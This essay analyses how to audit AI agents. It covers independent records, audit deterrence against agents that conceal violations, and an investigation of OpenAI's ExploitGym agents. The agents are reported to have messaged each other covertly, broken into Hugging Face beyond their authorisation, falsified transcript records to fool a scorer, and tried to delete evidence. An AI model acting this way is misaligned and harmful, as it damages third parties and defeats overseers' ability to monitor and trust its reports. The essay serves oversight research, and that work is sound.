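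How independent a record must be depends on whom the auditor has to distrust. The agent can't alter a record on a separate server run by the airline's finance department, which may satisfy the airline's managers. A passenger in dispute with the airline has reason to want a record that the airline can't alter either, such as her bank's record of the payment.

A second record is complete only if every relevant action passes through the component that writes that record. If the refund agent can also credit air miles directly in the loyalty database, the payment log will miss those refunds. Completeness therefore depends at least as much on the agent's permissions as on cryptography.

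Approvals should also be recorded outside the agent, because an agent often logs the approvals it receives. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The log shows only that somebody using that account clicked a button. For a $600 refund, the approval system should record who approved it, for which reservation and for what amount. Even then, the entry can't show whether the approver understood the case.

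Auditors can match the two records if they share an identifier, such as the task reference that Fortune (2026) describes, which contains no name or account number. When the records disagree, someone still has to find out why. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last possibility.

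### More audits or more durable evidence

An airline can't investigate every refund, so it may hope that the chance of an audit will deter misconduct. Suppose a violator gains *G* if an audit misses the violation and loses *R* if an audit catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty is at least as good for the violator when *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *R*). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the loss must be at least 9 times the gain if audits catch 10% of violations, and 19 times if they catch 5%. If the violator can secretly make the random draw up to five times and keep a favourable one, the chance of being caught falls from 10% to one in 100,000, and the loss would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

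An agent that breaks the rules may also hide the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealment, which might mean rewriting a command history or working through a part of the system with weaker logging. The AI provider commits in advance to a random choice of audit and sets the penalty. Agents differ in what they stand to gain.

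More frequent audits raise the expected penalty for a violation, which deters agents with little to gain. They also give agents that still commit violations more reason to conceal them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty lowers an agent's payoff by 100 and that an audit always finds an unconcealed violation. Concealment lowers the payoff by 15 and cuts the audit's chance of finding the violation to 20%.

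| Audit rate | Expected cost of violating openly | Expected cost with concealment | Agent that gains 12 | Agent that gains 50 | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 + 2 = 17 | Violates openly | Violates openly | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 15 + 6 = 21 | Does not violate | Violates and conceals | 6% |

Tripling the audits deters one agent, but the share of remaining violations that the airline catches falls from 10% to 6%. A manager who sees fewer violations in the audit reports can't tell how much of the drop comes from deterrence and how much from better concealment. Gans and Holden add that each remaining violator can also do more harm to third parties.

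Auditing cannot always deter an agent that conceals its violations. Let *c* be what the agent loses by concealing a violation, *d* the chance that an audit still finds it, and *S* the penalty. To deter an agent with gain *G* from violating and concealing, the audit rate must be at least (*G* − *c*)/(*d* × *S*). For the agent that gains 50 and loses 15 by concealing, this is 35/(0.2 × 100), or 175%, which is impossible. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the required rate to 17.5%. But if concealment erases the evidence completely, *d* is zero, and no audit rate or penalty is enough, because the agent always keeps a net gain of 35.

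A fine on a person can't usefully exceed what that person has. The provider of an AI agent, however, writes the agent's training objective and can in principle make the penalty as large as it likes. Rare audits can then deter every agent, as long as the evidence survives and the agent can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming. Suppose a violation gains the agent 50, and it can find out whether an audit is coming by giving up 10. It would then violate only when it was safe, and its expected profit would be 50 × (1 − *p*) − 10, where *p* is the audit rate. That stays positive until the audit rate reaches 80%, however large the penalty. Unpredictability therefore matters most when audits are rare and penalties are severe.

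The model suggests that an operator with a limited budget should pay first for records that the agent can't erase, and then for a modest number of random audits. If the agent can erase the log, it may mostly learn from extra audits how to hide violations better. But durable records deter violations only if someone reads them. The operator can also reduce the gain from violations, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it has no authorised way to finish a task.

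This argument is theoretical, and Gans and Holden measure no rates. They assume that agents understand the audit lottery and weigh penalties against gains. They acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers, which weakens the case for relying on penalties. They also acknowledge that an agent may lose nothing through concealment that uses the provider's resources, which strengthens the case for durable evidence. An airline that rents its model usually can't set training penalties, but it can control the agent's permissions and where the records go.

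### The case for ordinary logs

Better protection costs money but adds little delay. Aegis added only milliseconds to each tool call. Keys are more trouble, because staff have to store them away from the agent, replace them regularly, and keep the old public keys for as long as anyone may need to check an old entry. Anyone who steals a key can sign false entries until somebody notices. Accidents, such as a failed server migration, can also break a chain or lose part of a log, and investigators then have to work out whether anyone tampered with it. Keeping a second record may also duplicate personal data.

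Nian and colleagues reply that operators can record selectively and store hashes instead of full content. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that the second record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim. For a refund, these might be the amount, reservation, approval and time.

The better objection is that most people who read logs don't need this protection. An engineer fixing a bug has no reason to falsify the log, and will probably discover a wrong entry when the fix fails. Dai and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Three language models that read the scaffold's ordinary record, along with the failing test and the final code changes, identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. With the final code alone, they identified it in at most 17%. Adding the outside record changed their success rates by at most two percentage points in the main set of runs. Human graders were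 somewhat stricter about what counted as correct, but the ordering stayed the same. Misleading records were also fairly uncommon, at 33 of 365, and nearly all came from SWE-agent.

However, readers can't reliably tell when they have a bad record. One model flagged 49% of carefully altered records as altered, along with 5% of clean ones. Another flagged 85% and 42%, and panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. An operator therefore can't rely on somebody noticing when ordinary logs are no longer good enough. It has to decide in advance which actions need a second record. At an airline, payments, cancellations and approvals seem the obvious candidates.

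How far an evaluator can trust a log depends largely on whether the agent could benefit from a gap in it. The faults in τ-bench were safe to diagnose from ordinary logs because anyone could check the answer key against the written policy. Ordinary logs are less reliable in tests for cheating, because an agent that cheats may also hide the evidence. If an agent cheats in 10 of 100 runs and removes the evidence from six of them, the evaluator will report a rate of 4% instead of 10%. Running the test more times will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

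## What investigators could establish about OpenAI's agents in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work isolated from one another and the internet. Some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board. Around 700 of those joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

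Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from records that nobody designed for such an audit.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full reasoning text. The other was a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and the board held just over 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free API credits, mostly to have AI agents read the material.

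The board contains the messages agents sent, and the transcripts show who wrote each one, what reasoning came before it and which agents acted on it. By combining the two, the investigators could show that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack.

### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address. Searching this way is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it can miss participants whose transcripts lack the chosen signs, and it reveals little about how typical the selected agents were.

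On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the attack was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board, judged that 15 concerned the attack, and tried to find the author of each in the transcripts. They found three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. Because the sample was so small, three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere between 4% and 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The first set of transcripts therefore covered only about a quarter of the attack.

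For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, looking for the message board's name in ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

According to METR's appendix, the investigators could not draw confident conclusions after the first visit, and after the second they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could match almost any message to its writer and follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work.

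The investigators had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August but offered to continue without it. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take substantial time. It supplied the broader set only after both sides had estimated how much was missing, which suggests that outside investigators have a stronger case for more access when they can quantify what they lack.

### Estimating coverage by tracing messages

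The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set, this time counting messages on any subject. If the transcripts are complete, every message on the board should be traceable to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The share of messages that can be traced therefore estimates how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced each one. For six more, they found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a passage when the agent's computing environment reset. They could not trace the remaining message at all.

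METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because 99 out of 100 has a 95% interval that starts just below 95%. METR also concludes that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, which is reasonable, since 93 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, fits the pattern of untraced actions.

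Sampling messages works well for checking coverage of messages but less well for agents. Suppose 100 agents were missing from the dataset and each had written only one of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. A sample of 100 messages would have about an 85% chance of including none of their messages. The search for the board's name should have found most such agents, so the count of 1,200 agents is probably not far off.

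The test also does not cover communication that never reached the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store, but the investigators did not check this estimate carefully. Both organisations found agents exchanging information elsewhere, including on outside services. Scans of the transcripts suggest that these exchanges were a small minority, but the transcripts came from agents that OpenAI had found through the board or through signs of intrusion. They would not include a group of agents that stayed off the board and left no such signs.

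The test also cannot show whether somebody deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control of the package store to make deletion feasible. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think material changes are unlikely. They could have checked this directly if someone else had held a hash of the board from 13 July.

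### Reconstructing when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. The investigators could see the order of events within one agent's run, but without these times they often could not tell which of two agents had acted first.

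They solved most of this by finding moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance because it had asked the computer for the date. They then assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, they would estimate that step 220 happened at 14:10.

To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the actual time. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden time with close neighbours is easy to estimate.

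To check their timeline, the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen a clock, and the investigators' times for these were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between clock sightings, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. These results support the estimates, but ten checks cannot rule out occasional large errors. If a quarter of the estimates were badly wrong, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten checks would include none of the bad ones.

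An error of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly matters for an hourly chart of the attack's growth, but it matters more for deciding which agent discovered a technique first. Three agents seem to have discovered one technique before the agent whose version spread, and METR cannot say why the other three versions didn't spread. One possible explanation is that their estimated times are wrong.

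### Two accounts of the agents' tampering

METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of tool calls. The cases it found were all small, obvious tests, and it found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries. METR cannot rule out that it missed subtler falsification.

In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it.

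Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR read, or if OpenAI was referring only to attempts to rewrite earlier entries. Neither report has enough detail to tell. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking OpenAI's claims. Someone with access to the logs could probably find out in an afternoon by looking up a few of the falsified calls in each one.

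Agents on the board worked out the answers by an illegitimate route within hours, then put great effort into making their transcripts look legitimate. They did so because, after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers. Their behavior is a real case of the concealment in Gans and Holden's model.

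The agents seem not to have tried to disguise their reasoning text, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it too. METR isn't sure why they didn't. This helped the investigators, because the reasoning was their best evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

### What nobody could test without the main model

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the experimental model and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it.

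Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain it, but it prevented investigators from re-running the situations it had faced. They could count how many agents joined the attack, but not measure how often the model would join if it met the same message board again, or whether it would do so without requests from other agents. They also could not learn whether it would have done something worse, such as deleting Hugging Face's data, if that had helped its task. According to OpenAI's report, the company put the saved versions of the model in restricted storage, so it could presumably still allow these tests in a secure setting.

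Impossible tasks are the cause that most needs testing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But agents with unsolvable tasks also keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. A re-run could separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of longer work by giving the model tasks that are long and difficult but possible.

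OpenAI's own experiments suggest that giving its agents the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not specify which model it tested.

Re-runs could also help with a disagreement about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. METR argues that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce answers. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. An AI reader asked to pick one main motive for each agent chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%.

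METR's account fits the timing better, because the agents worked out the answers two days before anyone found a way into Hugging Face. Still, most agents gave both reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. A better test would be to tell the model in advance exactly how the scorer worked and see whether it still attacked.

### How reliable the AI investigators were

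Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents managed many others and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read only part of it, and they did not have time to use much of the output from several of their searches.

The AI readers made some clear mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls altogether, and a later search designed to find them missed a case the investigators already knew about. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

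The results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. With a strict search, they found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches gave a figure of around 50%. They did not validate most of these searches against human labels.

The AI readers' charitable interpretations are more worrying than their mistakes. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

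GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model may also be inclined to excuse behaviour that it would show itself, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

This matters most for the reassuring findings. A person can confirm an AI reader's report that an agent broke into a server by looking at the passage, but confirming a report that agents hardly ever tried to deceive humans would require reading everything the AI reader passed over. A lenient AI reader would report hardly any deception whether or not that was true. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but this adds less support than it seems to, because OpenAI relied on automated reviews as well.

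The investigators could have reduced the problem by having another developer's model read a random sample and checking the disagreements by hand. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no one could have covered this much material in the time available, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

### Records that nobody was reading

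Most of this evidence existed while the attack was under way. The agents had written down that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring of reasoning text on staff using its models for coding, and much less on research workloads such as this evaluation.

OpenAI's other monitoring had already picked up several warning signs:

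| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
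| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by internal accounts | Stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert is the most revealing, because responders received it and understood roughly what the agents were doing. OpenAI adds that the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. More logging would not have solved that problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights OpenAI's admission that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

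OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing their records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Because the companies had collected their evidence separately, the match was much more convincing than either set of records alone.

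OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, and a system that can detect a past incident may not detect the next one. The report also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which determines whether staff will take an alert seriously. In a separate exercise described on METR's blog, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses.

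OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This rule may help as much as the monitoring, and it would probably have stopped the June run.

### The dispute over independence

Critics of the investigation object that OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and publish. They do not generally accuse the investigators of errors. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

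OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and of each agent's computing budget. The missing budgets matter because longer reasoning was linked to use of the message board.

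Critics add that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which gives METR a reason to be gentle. Some want investigators to have legal powers like those of plane crash investigators.

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from API credits. It states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and twice inviting the investigators back.

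The terms seem to have been somewhat better than earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post for OpenAI's approval. The 2026 report describes a power for OpenAI to redact, but no general power to approve.

The published findings also give some reason to trust the investigators, who reported that agents had falsified some of the records, measured how incomplete OpenAI's first selection was, and contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive. Investigators who mainly wanted to please OpenAI would probably have left these findings out. The limits on scope are harder to excuse, because honest answers to the questions within the scope cannot answer the questions outside it. METR's later agreement with OpenAI does not reopen the July investigation.

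OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but shows less of the evidence. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the agents' prompt and the example messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. METR summarises the prompt but doesn't reproduce it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits, even though the prompt is probably one of the shortest records in the case.
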